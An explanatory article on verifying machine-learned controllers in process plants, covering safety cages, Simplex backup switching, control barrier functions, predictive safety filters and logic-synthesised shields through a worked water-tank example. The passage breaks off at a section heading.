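# Verification of learned controllers in industrial settings: safety cages, automated test generation and synthetic data

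## What is a learned controller, and what does verifying one mean?

A learned controller is a machine-learning component that sets valves, motors or temperatures in a physical process. Engineers fit its behaviour to data or let an algorithm find it by trial and error, instead of writing it down as rules. The process or machine it controls is called the plant. Verifying a learned controller means producing evidence that the controller and plant, running together, meet stated requirements, above all that they do not injure people, release material or wreck equipment. The evidence can come from mathematical proof, automated searches for failures, simulation and operating records. Many engineers also add a safety cage, a simpler mechanism that monitors the learned controller and overrides it when necessary. Much of the research concerns cars, aircraft and robots, so engineers need to re-examine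 its results before relying on them in a factory or chemical plant.

Learned controllers predate the current interest in them. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2001 review that found neural networks in safety-related uses in power generation, process industries and transport, many of them for automatic control. Adoption has still been cautious. The review article *AI in chemical engineering* (2026) describes learned control as a complement to established methods and autonomous plant operation as largely a research topic.

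### The control loop

In a control loop, a sensor measures the plant, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and an actuator such as a valve carries out the command. Engineers call this a closed loop because each command changes the plant and therefore the next measurement. A wrong command can therefore do more than immediate harm, because it can also move the plant into a condition in which nobody has tried the controller.

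A water tank shows the mechanics. It is an illustration with invented numbers, small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve again for cages, proofs and test generation. The tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and its level h must stay at or below 3.0 m. Water enters at a rate w that varies between 0.01 and 0.03 cubic metres a second and that the controller cannot influence. Water leaves through a valve at a rate u between 0 and 0.04. The controller acts every 10 s. In that time the volume changes by 10(w − u) cubic metres, and division by the floor area gives the new level:

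h(next) = h + 5(w − u)

At a level of 2.5 m, with 0.03 coming in and 0.02 going out, the level ten seconds later is 2.55 m.

Most industrial loops use PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Let e be the height of the level above its target, the setpoint. The controller computes

u = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of past errors) + K₃ · (latest change in e)

The proportional term opens the valve further when the water is higher. The integral term removes any lasting offset from the setpoint, and the derivative term responds to how fast the water is rising. An engineer tunes three numbers and can explain what each does.

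Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant, here the tank equation. At each step it searches for the series of future valve settings that minimizes an objective, such as the squared distance from the setpoint plus a penalty for moving the valve. It considers only plans that keep the predicted level at or below 3.0 m and the valve setting between 0 and 0.04. MPC applies the first setting of the best plan, discards the rest, and repeats the search from the next measurement. The safety limit is therefore part of the calculation, but how well it protects the tank depends on the accuracy of the model and the inflow forecast.

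A learned controller replaces the formula or the search with a fitted function, usually a neural network. Engineers can train the network by imitation, recording what operators or an existing controller did in each plant state and adjusting the network until its outputs match the record. The record covers only states that occurred under competent control, so a small error can take the plant into states where the network has no training data and its next error may be larger.

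The other way is reinforcement learning. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it as an algorithm trying actions, receiving rewards or penalties, and adjusting itself to maximize the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observed states to actions. Because the trials include bad actions, engineers prefer to run them on a simulator. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that engineers at the Japanese company trained the controller on a dynamic model of the plant. Operators then reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller received direct control only after this stage.

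*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that standard algorithms optimise a cumulative cost and give no explicit guarantee that the plant will stay within its constraints, either during learning or afterwards. The tutorial separates statistical safety, in which the constraints hold in expectation, from hard safety, in which they hold at every time step. For the tank, statistical safety would mean a level that averages 2.4 m, and hard safety a level that never passes 3.0 m. Process plants typically need hard safety both in training and in use, but standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning mostly offer statistical safety, and only after training has ended.

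Suppose that training on the tank has produced this controller:

u = 0.02 · max(0, h − 1.5), capped at 0.04

The valve stays shut up to 1.5 m and opens in proportion to the level above that. With a steady inflow of 0.02, the level settles at 2.5 m. This short rule stands in for a real network, which might have thousands of parameters and no such readable form, so that anybody can check the arithmetic. In a delayed version of the tank, each command reaches the valve 60 s late, so the valve responds to a level that is six steps old. This makes the closed loop different even though the controller is the same.

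### The layers around the controller

A plant has other protections besides its controller. If the level in the tank climbs too high, an alarm calls an operator. If the operator does not respond in time, an interlock with its own wiring or program shuts off the feed. The last protection is a relief device, which for the tank is an overflow pipe that carries the excess to a safe place without any electronics. A safety cage acts earlier than the interlock, correcting the learned controller's commands while the plant keeps running.

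Learned controllers occupy different places in this arrangement. *Closed Loop AI and Process Control*, by the vendor Imubit, describes a controller that adjusts the targets of the conventional control system within limits that plant engineers set. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes one on a distillation column that moves the manipulated variable directly and connects to the plant's interlocks. If Imubit's controller sets a bad target, the conventional loops still approach it in their usual way, whereas a bad output from the column controller is immediately a bad actuator setting, so the plant depends more on the layers outside that controller.

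The protection those layers give depends on how independent they are and how often the controller provokes a demand on them. If the controller, the alarm and the interlock all read the same level sensor, a sensor stuck at 2.0 m disables all three. If the interlock fails once in every hundred demands, a controller that provokes one demand in ten years gives roughly one overflow in a thousand years, not counting the overflow pipe. A learned controller that provokes one demand a year gives roughly one overflow in a hundred years with the same interlock. An operator who proposes to rely on the interlock therefore still needs evidence about the learned controller.

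### Verification, validation, safety and reliability

Engineers use "verification" loosely for all gathering of such evidence, but the safety standards divide the work into verification and validation. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues take their definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions. Verification confirms that the output of each development phase meets the objectives and requirements for that phase. Validation confirms, from evidence such as test results, that the system meets its safety specification. For the tank, verification might establish that the rule keeps the level at or below 3.0 m for every inflow between 0.01 and 0.03. Validation would examine the installed equipment to check whether the inflow stays in that range and whether the valve moves when the command arrives. A proof about the prompt valve is not evidence about the delayed one,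 and only a measurement on the plant would show which valve the operator has.

Safety is a matter of degree. The National Academies define risk by the frequency and severity of harm, including damage to property and the environment, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. Reliability, by contrast, is the probability that a component performs its required functions without failure for a given time in specified environments (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*). Performance concerns what the owner wants from the plant, such as yield, energy use or steady quality.

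A controller can be safe without being reliable, or perform well without being safe. One that holds the tank's valve wide open will never let the tank overflow, but it will never keep any water in it either. Another might trip the interlock every week. Nobody gets hurt, but the plant is unreliable, and each restart may bring new hazards. A third might cut energy use for a year by holding the level just under the limit, which is good performance but weak evidence of safety. Claims about learned controllers often rest on performance figures, which do not show whether a controller is safe.

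### Why ordinary software checks fail

Engineers develop conventional safety software from a specification. They write requirements, derive a design from them, write code for the design, and then test each stage against the document that preceded it. Machine learning starts from data instead. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between the two workflows, and it undermines three checks that safety engineers rely on heavily.

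In a code review, a reviewer of ordinary control software can trace a line that closes a valve back to the requirement behind it. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its code multiplies and adds numbers and looks much the same whether the network controls a furnace or sorts photographs. The network's behavior depends on its trained weights, and Borg and colleagues note that a large network may have hundreds of millions of them. No reviewer can read those weights one by one and say what the network will do.

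Structural coverage fails for a related reason. It measures the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed, because untested code may hide a fault. In many networks, a single input executes every line of code, so one test yields full coverage but almost no information. The tank rule, which is not a network, has a similar problem. It has three branches (valve shut, valve in proportion, valve at its cap), and tests at 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0 m exercise all of them. Coverage is complete for both the prompt and the delayed tank, but the tester still does not know whether either will overflow. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead, but Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call the value of such metrics questionable.

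The remaining check is the comparison with complete requirements. Engineers often choose learning because nobody can write down the full rule, so the training data serve as an implicit specification, including any gaps. A NASA report that Borg and colleagues summarise ranks complete requirements as the hardest obstacle to certifying adaptive systems in aerospace. Requirements are easier to state in process control than in car vision. "The level stays at or below 3.0 m" is exact and a sensor can check it, whereas nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Plant engineers cannot write down the right valve setting for every combination of dozens of measurements, but they can state the requirement on the closed loop. This favours methods that examine the controller and the plant running together.

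Testing for accuracy does not fill the gap. The National Academies observe that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The warning is fair, but it compares errors per image with dangerous failures over time, and a single error in a plant often does no harm. At 2.5 m and full inflow, one command that wrongly shuts the tank's valve raises the level by 0.15 m, and it takes four such commands in a row to pass the limit. The danger comes from runs of errors, and a learned controller is prone to them because it repeats its mistake for as long as the plant stays in the condition that caused it. The National Academies add that it is difficult with existing methods to recognise whether the training data cover a new input, so the controller may give no warning that such a run has begun.

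### The SMILE project and later practitioner studies

Several of the remedies now being studied for industrial plants appeared together in SMILE, a Swedish car project by the research institute RISE, Volvo AB, Volvo Cars and two engineering firms. Borg and colleagues report its results. The project studied perception, meaning deep networks that recognise objects in camera images, rather than control. The team held six workshops with industry partners and traced citations from 14 initial papers until they had 64. Of these, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007 and dealt mostly with neural networks in adaptive flight controllers. Another 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016 and were mostly about cars. The older aerospace work is closer to industrial control because its networks acted on a physical system in closed loop.

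Workshop participants favoured a safety cage that would compare incoming data with the training data and, when an input looked unfamiliar, hand over to a "safe track" with no machine learning in it. They expected heavy use of simulated tests, especially for rare and dangerous traffic situations. They also discussed synthetic data, which a simulator or generative model produces, and transfer learning, the reuse of a model or its training data in a new setting. One proposal was to train a network first on simulator images, then on public road data, then on pictures from the region where the car would drive. Because SMILE included makers of both cars and trucks, the researchers also asked how far images taken from the height of a car could be reused for a truck. Participants had no way to measure how well training data match the intended surroundings, and wanted one. At this stage, the researchers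 collected these ideas and asked practitioners what they thought, but did not test any of them.

That survey ran in July and August 2017 and received 49 responses: 20 from automotive, 14 from aerospace, 5 from the process industry, and the rest from railways, government and elsewhere.

| Statement or rating | Respondents (of 49) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in safety-critical uses will matter to my organisation | 29 | 59.2% |
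| My organisation finds verification and validation of machine learning particularly hard | 29 | 59.2% |
| My organisation is well prepared for it | 10 | 20.4% |
| Robustness is an extremely important challenge | 29 | 59.2% |
| Simulated test cases are extremely promising | 18 | 36.7% |

Respondents rated probabilistic methods the least promising, although these were among the most common proposals in the academic papers. The figures need careful interpretation because the team recruited through its own network and LinkedIn groups, none of the 49 respondents claimed to be an expert in machine learning, and five process engineers are too few to represent an industry. Borg and colleagues use a formal definition of "robustness", which is correct function under invalid inputs or stressful conditions, but workshop participants often used the word to mean little more than something one can trust.

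The survey is best read as a record of what engineers expected in 2017, when many of them had little basis for those expectations. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a worldwide survey from 2019 in which rule-based and other traditional algorithms still dominated autonomous functions and only 12% of the cases used machine learning.

*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, 2025) is the recent study closest to SMILE's subject. It examines the instructions people follow when they label training images, and draws on 19 interviews at six companies and four research organisations that work on perception for self-driving cars. Interviewees described ambiguous and inconsistent instructions, requirements that kept changing, unusual cases that nobody knew how to label, and too few resources. Flaws in the instructions passed into the labelled data and then into the perception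 system. SMILE's literature review had found no proposed solution to the problem of specifying requirements, and the interviews suggest that practitioners still struggle with it. Standards have begun to address it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how engineers working on vehicles under the specification ISO/PAS 8800 link each safety requirement to a matching requirement on the data.

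Simulated testing, the method respondents preferred in 2017, has since been applied to industrial robots. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a test framework built with ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged inspection robots. Eight of the company's engineers judged it effective, but the performance details are confidential, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the engineers' opinion. Verifying a robot that walks through a plant is also a different problem from verifying a controller that runs the plant. Neither this survey nor Saeeda's interviews included the people who operate reactors, furnaces or distillation columns, and SMILE's five respondents are still very little evidence of what those operators think.

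## How does a safety cage decide when to overrule the controller?

A safety cage overrules a learned controller when a check on the controller's input or output fails. An input cage compares the controller's measurements with its training data and takes over when they look unlike that data. An output cage calculates whether the controller's latest command could lead the plant out of a safe region.

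Input cages and output cages catch different faults. Suppose the training data for the tank covered levels from 1.8 to 2.95 m. At 1.0 m an input cage takes over because the level is outside that range, although the water is two metres below the limit. At 2.9 m it accepts a command to shut the valve because the level is within the range, and at full inflow the water passes 3.0 m within ten seconds. An output cage accepts any command at 1.0 m and blocks the command to shut the valve at 2.9 m.

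### Comparing inputs with the training data

Participants in the SMILE workshops favoured an input cage. It uses novelty detection, Borg and colleagues' term for scoring how far each new input lies from the training data, and hands over to the safe track when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can verify the safe track by conventional methods.

The simplest score is based on whether each measurement falls within its range in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations. Under the tank rule, level and outflow rise together: the outflow is 0.010 at 2.0 m and 0.024 at 2.7 m. A sticking valve might produce a reading of 2.7 m with an outflow of 0.010, two ordinary values that never occurred together in the training data. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training example, with each measurement scaled by its usual spread, would detect the mismatch. For camera images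 or hundreds of sensors, engineers often train a second network to compress and rebuild each input, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. The cage then contains machine learning too, so engineers also need evidence that this second network works reliably.

A safety cage can also monitor how confident the network is. Borg and colleagues summarise work by Kush Varshney on classifiers that refer uncertain cases to a human operator. Designers commonly assume that a classifier is least confident near the boundary between two classes. This assumption can fail where training examples are scarce, so the classifier has to refer cases near the boundary and cases where it has seen too little data. A controller that outputs a valve setting has no class boundary, but the problem of scarce data applies to it equally.

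If an engineer sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it, a monitor that checks every 10 s will raise about 86 false alarms a day. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

Input cages matter most in car vision, where requirements are hard to state. In a process plant, an output cage can usually test the required limit directly, but an input monitor is still useful because it may detect a new feedstock or a fouled heat exchanger while the plant is far from any limit.

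### Fixed limits and rate limits

The most basic output cage keeps the command between two fixed numbers. For the tank, a minimum outflow of 0.03 would prevent any overflow, because the outflow could never be less than the largest possible inflow. It would also empty the tank at lower inflows. At an inflow of 0.02, for example, the level would fall by 5 cm every ten seconds. A minimum of 0.01 would keep more water in the tank, but at full inflow the level could then rise by 10 cm per step until the tank overflowed. Fixed limits are suited to blocking commands that are dangerous in every plant state, such as a furnace setpoint above the rating of the lining.

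A limit that changes with the plant state is less crude. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, built one for a simulated car that follows another on a motorway. The cage calculates two quantities:

time headway = distance to the car in front ÷ own speed

time to collision = distance to the car in front ÷ closing speed

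The safety cage needs both time to collision and headway to assess risk. If two cars are 20 m apart and both travelling at 25 m/s, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the headway is only 0.8 s, too short for the follower to react to sudden braking. When the risk passes a threshold, the cage sets a minimum braking force, and the car applies whichever is harder, the network's braking or the cage's. The cage therefore only has to specify the minimum acceptable braking, not the best action.

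The tank has a direct equivalent. The inflow may be as high as 0.03, so the cage accepts an outflow u only if

h + 5(0.03 − u) ≤ 3.0

At 2.85 m or lower, the cage lets every command through. It requires an outflow of at least 0.01 at 2.9 m and at least 0.03 at 3.0 m, and sends the larger of this minimum and the controller's own command. Kuutti and colleagues' risk thresholds have no meaning in a plant, but engineers can apply the same principle of a minimum safe response wherever they know the plant equation and the worst disturbance.

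Engineers also limit how fast a command may change. For example, if the equipment downstream of the tank cannot take surges, the valve might be allowed to move by at most 0.01 per step. This limit stops a faulty controller from slamming the valve shut, but it also stops the cage from opening it quickly, so the check above is no longer reliable.

### Why checking the next step is not enough

When the rate-limited tank is at 2.9 m with the valve shut, the largest available command is 0.01. This command passes the check, and at full inflow the level rises to exactly 3.0 m. On the next step the largest command is 0.02, which is still less than the inflow, so the level rises to 3.05 m. No command at 2.9 m could have prevented this, so the cage should have intervened earlier.

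The cage needs an invariant set, which is a set of plant states from which some allowed action always keeps the plant inside the set, whatever the disturbance does. For this tank, a state is the level and the valve position. If the valve is shut, opening it at full speed gives outflows of 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.03, during which the level can rise by 0.10, 0.05 and 0 m respectively, so the level must be no higher than 2.85 m. The highest safe level is 2.95 m with the valve at 0.01, and 3.0 m with the valve at 0.02 or more.

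A cage that accepts only commands leading back into this set will never run out of acceptable commands, because every state in the set has at least one. This guarantee holds only while the tank equation, the level reading and the assumed maximum inflow are correct.

An invariant set can be much smaller than the set of states that satisfy the limit, and it can be empty. If the valve could pass at most 0.025, a lasting inflow of 0.03 would eventually overfill the tank from any level. No cage could prevent that, so the operator would have to fit a larger valve or restrict the feed.

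Delay shrinks the set in a different way. Return to the tank without a rate limit, but let each command reach the valve 60 s late. When the cage considers a new command, six earlier ones are still on their way, and it can't recall them. The highest level the water can reach before the new command acts is

P = h + 5[(0.03 − u₁) + (0.03 − u₂) + … + (0.03 − u₆)]

where u₁ to u₆ are the commands already sent. If each was 0.01, the level can rise by 6 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.6 m, so the cage needs it to be no higher than 2.4 m now. At 2.9 m the check for the prompt valve would still accept an outflow of 0.01, although the water could reach 3.5 m even if the cage ordered the valve fully open at once. The correct check for a new command u is

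P + 5(0.03 − u) ≤ 3.0

The figure of 2.4 m depends on the controller's recent commands. The level may be as high as 3.0 m after six commands of 0.03, but no higher than 2.1 m after six commands to shut the valve. A cage that kept no record of past commands would have to assume the worst case and intervene from 2.1 m upwards, so it would constantly overrule the learned controller at its normal level of 2.5 m. With a record of six commands of 0.02, the cage calculates P as 2.8 m and accepts another 0.02.

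Long delays are common in process plants, where material takes time to travel through pipes and a laboratory may need hours to analyse a sample. Cages developed for cars and small robots often react to the present state within a fraction of a second, so engineers should check whether such a design can handle these delays before reusing it.

### Simplex: switching to a backup controller

One influential cage design, Simplex, began as a way to change factory software without stopping the factory. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a case in which researchers had improved yield and quality on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted the process. Simplex runs the new controller alongside a trusted one and returns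 control to the trusted one if the new one misbehaves. Sha and colleagues had ordinary programming errors in mind, but the design suits a neural network equally well because it assumes nothing about how the new controller works inside.

Sha and colleagues divide plant states into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are needed for the plant to run correctly, and hazardous states lie between the two. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. In the tank, levels above 3.0 m are mishaps, and the designer must choose where the operational range ends.

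The slower the monitor reacts, the wider the margin must be. In one version of Simplex, three computers monitor one another, and the two that are not in control can vote out the one that is. Sha and colleagues report a proof that they do so within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. For the tank, that means up to 20 s. The level can rise by 0.30 m in that time with the valve shut, so the operational range should end at 2.7 m or lower.

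A component called the safety unit sits between the new controller and the rest of the system. It handles the controller's communications, which can include the signals to the equipment, so it can hold the plant in a safe state. Designers can also give it priority on the processor so that a runaway program cannot stop it from running.

Simplex brings in a new controller gradually. The new controller first receives live data and calculates commands, which the system monitors but does not use. Once its output has settled, the system switches the old controller off and the new one on. The trial run exposes crashes and absurd outputs, but it reveals little about how the new controller will behave in the closed loop, because the plant is still responding to the old controller's commands.

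Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, and invited audience members to insert bugs into the control program. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. A pendulum has a few easily measured states and well-known equations. Many plants have neither, so the demonstration is better evidence for the switching mechanism than for any particular boundary between safe and unsafe states.

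*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If the test fails or the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. In a control loop, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to predict the state the command would produce, and to reject the command if that state might lie outside the region that the simple controller can stabilise. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

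Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should fly only in states where the secondary controller could take over. A plant operator who installs a learned controller often has a similar fallback in the PID loops that ran the plant before. However, the good record of those loops covers only the states in which they ran the plant. If the learned controller's benefit comes from working closer to a limit, it takes the plant into states where the PID loops have little record.

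The designer therefore has to find out from which states the backup controller can recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, discuss several ways to do this when the main controller is a neural network:

- Lyapunov methods use a quantity, similar to energy, that the backup controller always reduces. Within a suitable contour of that quantity the plant is certain to return to its resting point. The estimate is conservative, but the method needs a fairly simple plant and backup.
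- Reachability analysis calculates every state the plant could reach from the present one. It gives a direct warning, but may demand too much memory and processing for a real-time system, and it scales badly as the number of plant variables grows.
- A safety envelope sets limits on speed, position or distance where nobody can write equations for all the dangerous situations.

Nesti and colleagues used a Lyapunov region for a rotary pendulum and an envelope for a small wheeled rover. In both systems the network runs in one isolated part of the computer, while the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors run in another. This separation also lets the system switch to the backup when the network's command arrives too late.

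### Heckemann's safety cage and Adler's supervisor

Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) brought the term "safety cage" to car software in *Safe automotive software*. With ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, about to appear, they warned that certifying complex driver-assistance algorithms could be very difficult or even impossible. They proposed adaptive software cages that would use data from several sensors and that engineers could formally verify, so that the control function itself would have to meet lighter safety requirements.

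Borg and colleagues describe a safety cage that continuously monitors sensor data and separates a valid area of operation from an invalid one that can lead to hazards. If the vehicle is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers an emergency stop or limits what the function may do. In an adaptive cage, the boundary between the areas moves with the situation, as Kuutti and colleagues' braking limit does.

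ISO 26262 grades safety functions from A to D, with the strictest development rules at D. Under Heckemann's scheme, the complex control function needs only ordinary quality management, while the simple cage has to meet the higher grade. The same division is attractive in a plant, but it works only if the cage is independent and has its own level sensor.

Adler and colleagues start from the hazards instead. Their four-step method, as reported by Borg and colleagues, identifies the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation, and they then design a supervisor for each. Kuutti and colleagues quote the example of accelerating when a slower vehicle is close in front. For the tank, it would be closing the valve when the level is above 2.85 m. Process engineers already do something similar in a hazard and operability study, where a team works through every deviation that could cause harm,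 so a plant may already have most of the list. However, a supervisor tailored to one set of malfunctions may be useless for another system.

Later car designs also kept the supervisor separate from the controller. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) proposes a fault-tolerant architecture with one channel for normal driving and another for the supervisor. The safe action is different in a plant. A car can usually brake, but cutting the flow to a reactor may remove its cooling, so engineers have to work out the safe action for each process.

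### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely when the check fails. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction, because it restricts how fast the plant may approach its limit. The function, B, is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the prompt tank it can simply be the remaining headroom, B = 3.0 − h. The command must satisfy

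dB/dt ≥ −αB

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. While B is large the headroom may shrink quickly. As B approaches zero it may shrink only slowly, and at zero it may not shrink at all. For a controller that acts at fixed intervals, the matching condition is

B(next) ≥ (1 − γ)B, with γ between 0 and 1

For the tank at full inflow this becomes

u ≥ 0.03 − γ(3.0 − h)/5

With γ = 1 this is the earlier one-step check. A smaller γ makes the cage intervene earlier and more gently.

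| Level (m) | Minimum outflow, γ = 1 | Minimum outflow, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2.75 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2.90 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 3.00 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The cage then looks for the permitted command closest to the learned controller's command u_L:

minimise (u − u_L)², subject to the barrier condition and 0 ≤ u ≤ 0.04

With a single valve, the cage sends the larger of u_L and the minimum in the table. If the controller commands 0.020 at 2.9 m and γ is 0.2, the cage sends 0.026. If the tank instead has two outlet valves and the controller commands 0.010 from each, their total must rise from 0.020 to 0.026, and the closest permitted pair is 0.013 and 0.013. When the rate of change of B depends linearly on the commands, finding the closest permitted commands is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

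The smallest numerical change is not always the least disruptive to the process. Moving one of those valves might upset a downstream column, while the other only feeds a storage tank. An engineer can give the sensitive valve a higher weight in the sum so that the cage moves it less.

Finding B is the hard part. Headroom alone does not work for the rate-limited tank, because no available command satisfies the condition at 3.0 m with the valve shut. For the delayed tank, B = 3.0 − P works, where P is the worst-case level accounting for the six commands still in transit. In a plant with dozens of interacting variables, engineers cannot find such a function by inspection, so they have to search for a candidate and prove it valid before the controller runs.

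### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter works without a full description of the invariant set. At every step, it searches for a plan whose first command is as close as possible to the learned controller's, that keeps the predicted plant within its limits, and that ends in a small set of states engineers already know to be invariant. It uses the same kind of search as MPC, the model-based method described earlier, but doesn't optimize yield or energy use.

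In the rate-limited tank, the level is 2.775 m, the valve is shut, and the learned controller's command would keep it shut. The one-step check allows this command because the level cannot pass 2.925 m in the next ten seconds. The filter's search extends further ahead than this check. Its known invariant set is any level up to 3.0 m with the valve at 0.03 or more.

| Time | Valve, if shut for one more step | Highest possible level (m) | Valve, filter's plan | Highest possible level (m) |
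|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0 | 2.925 | 0.005 | 2.900 |
| 20 s | 0.010 | 3.025 | 0.015 | 2.975 |
| 30 s | 0.020 | 3.075 | 0.025 | 3.000 |
| 40 s | 0.030 | 3.075 | 0.030 | 3.000 |

If the valve stays shut now, even opening it at full speed afterwards would be too late. The smallest first move that can still be followed by a safe plan is 0.005, so the filter sends that and stores the rest of the plan.

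Ten seconds later, the filter searches again from the new measurement. If the inflow was only 0.02, the level is 2.85 m instead of the 2.90 m the plan allowed for, so the learned controller has more freedom. If the search fails or takes too long, the filter sends the next command in the stored plan, 0.015. It can continue with 0.025 and 0.03, then hold the valve there. The filter therefore has a workable backup plan at every step, provided it found one at the start and the model's worst case covers what the plant does.

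Process engineers have used MPC for decades and often have a suitable model, so this design fits a process plant well, but it needs the most computation of the four. In the tank, the highest inflow is clearly the worst case. Where temperature, feed composition and flow all vary together, the filter must guard against many combinations, and it may keep the plant far from its limits to do so.

### Shields synthesised from logical specifications

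Some requirements concern order and timing more than a numerical limit. In a batch plant, for example, the drain may have to stay closed while the reactor is filling, or the cooling may have to run for ten minutes after a certain ingredient goes in. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. From these rules, an algorithm can then build a cage, which researchers call a shield.

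The algorithm treats control as a game in which the controller issues a command, the surroundings produce the worst possible disturbance, and the controller loses if the plant ever breaks a rule. The designer divides continuous quantities into bands so that the number of states is finite. The algorithm starts with every state that obeys the rules. It then removes each state from which no command is guaranteed to keep the plant within the remaining states, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

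In the rate-limited tank, the valve has positions 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 and can move by at most one position per step. The level must never exceed 3.0 m. The table gives the highest level that remains after each round.

| Valve position | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 0.02 or more | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

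In round 1, the algorithm keeps the state with the valve shut at 2.90 m, because opening the valve to 0.01 leads to 3.00 m, which is still in the set. In round 2 it removes that state, because it has already removed 3.00 m with the valve at 0.01. Round 3 changes nothing, and the remaining states are the invariant set found by hand. The shield lets a shut valve stay shut only up to 2.70 m, since one more step at full inflow brings the level to 2.85 m. It can give the controller a list of allowed commands in advance, or replace a forbidden command after the controller chooses it.

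The number of states limits this method. Ten measurements, each divided into 20 bands, produce about ten trillion combinations. Shields therefore suit valve sequences, batch steps and small subsystems better than a whole refinery unit.

Researchers also use the word "shield" for short programs that they derive by other means. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, compare two of them on a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. An existing method, VRL, predicts the next state and inserts it into a polynomial with 15 terms called a barrier certificate. A positive result means that the state is unsafe, and a simple linear controller takes over. Their own method, Aegis, calculates a safe command k from the drone's angle η and its rate of turn ω:

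k = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the network's command differs from k by more than 0.59, the shield sends k instead. At η = 0.1 and ω = 0.2, k is about −0.31, so the shield allows a command of 0.2 but replaces a command of 0.4 with k.

Shi and colleagues designed Aegis to run faster and intervene less often than VRL. They verify the linear controller formally and choose the threshold by an automated search that minimises unnecessary interventions. The threshold needs its own evidence, because a proof about the linear controller does not cover a command that differs from that controller's command by 0.5. A plant engineer adapting Aegis would have to derive the linear controller and the threshold again from a model of the plant.

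### Returning control without rapid switching

After an intervention, the cage has to decide when the learned controller may resume. If it returns control as soon as the next command passes the check, the two controllers can alternate rapidly. Suppose the tank has full inflow, a fault makes the learned controller command a shut valve at every step, and the backup opens the valve to 0.04. At 3.0 m the cage switches to the backup, and three steps later the level is 2.85 m. The check now accepts a shut valve, so the learned controller resumes, and one step later the level is back at 3.0 m. This cycle repeats every 40 s and eventually wears out the equipment. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable if the designer does not handle the switching properly.

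They list dead zones, hysteresis and blending as remedies. Hysteresis uses different thresholds for taking over and handing back control. If the cage takes over at the same point but doesn't hand back control until the level has fallen to 2.4 m, each 160 s cycle consists of twelve steps under the backup and four under the faulty controller. Kuutti and colleagues' cage does something similar by braking until the car is back in a low-risk region.

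Blending replaces the switch with a gradual change. The backup controller's share of the command could grow from 0 to 100% as the level rises from 2.4 to 3.0 m. With the same fault, the tank would settle at 2.85 m, where the backup's share is 75% and the outflow equals the inflow. This works because more outflow always helps. In other systems, a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, steering left and steering right may both avoid an obstacle, while a mixture of the two steers straight into it.

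Cages that make the smallest correction have less trouble with switching. When the level reaches 3.0 m under the faulty controller, they raise the outflow to 0.03 and hold it there, so the valve stops moving. But the level stays at its limit for as long as the fault and the full inflow last.

A controller with an integral term, or a network with internal memory, can also build up errors while its commands have no effect, then cause a jolt when it resumes. Sha and colleagues' procedure for new software, which gives the waiting controller live data and reconnects it only when its output has settled, helps here too. None of these measures repairs a faulty controller, as the 160 s cycle shows. A designer can have the cage count its interventions and, after a set number within an hour, leave the backup in control until an operator has found the cause.

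## How well do safety cages work, and how do they fail?

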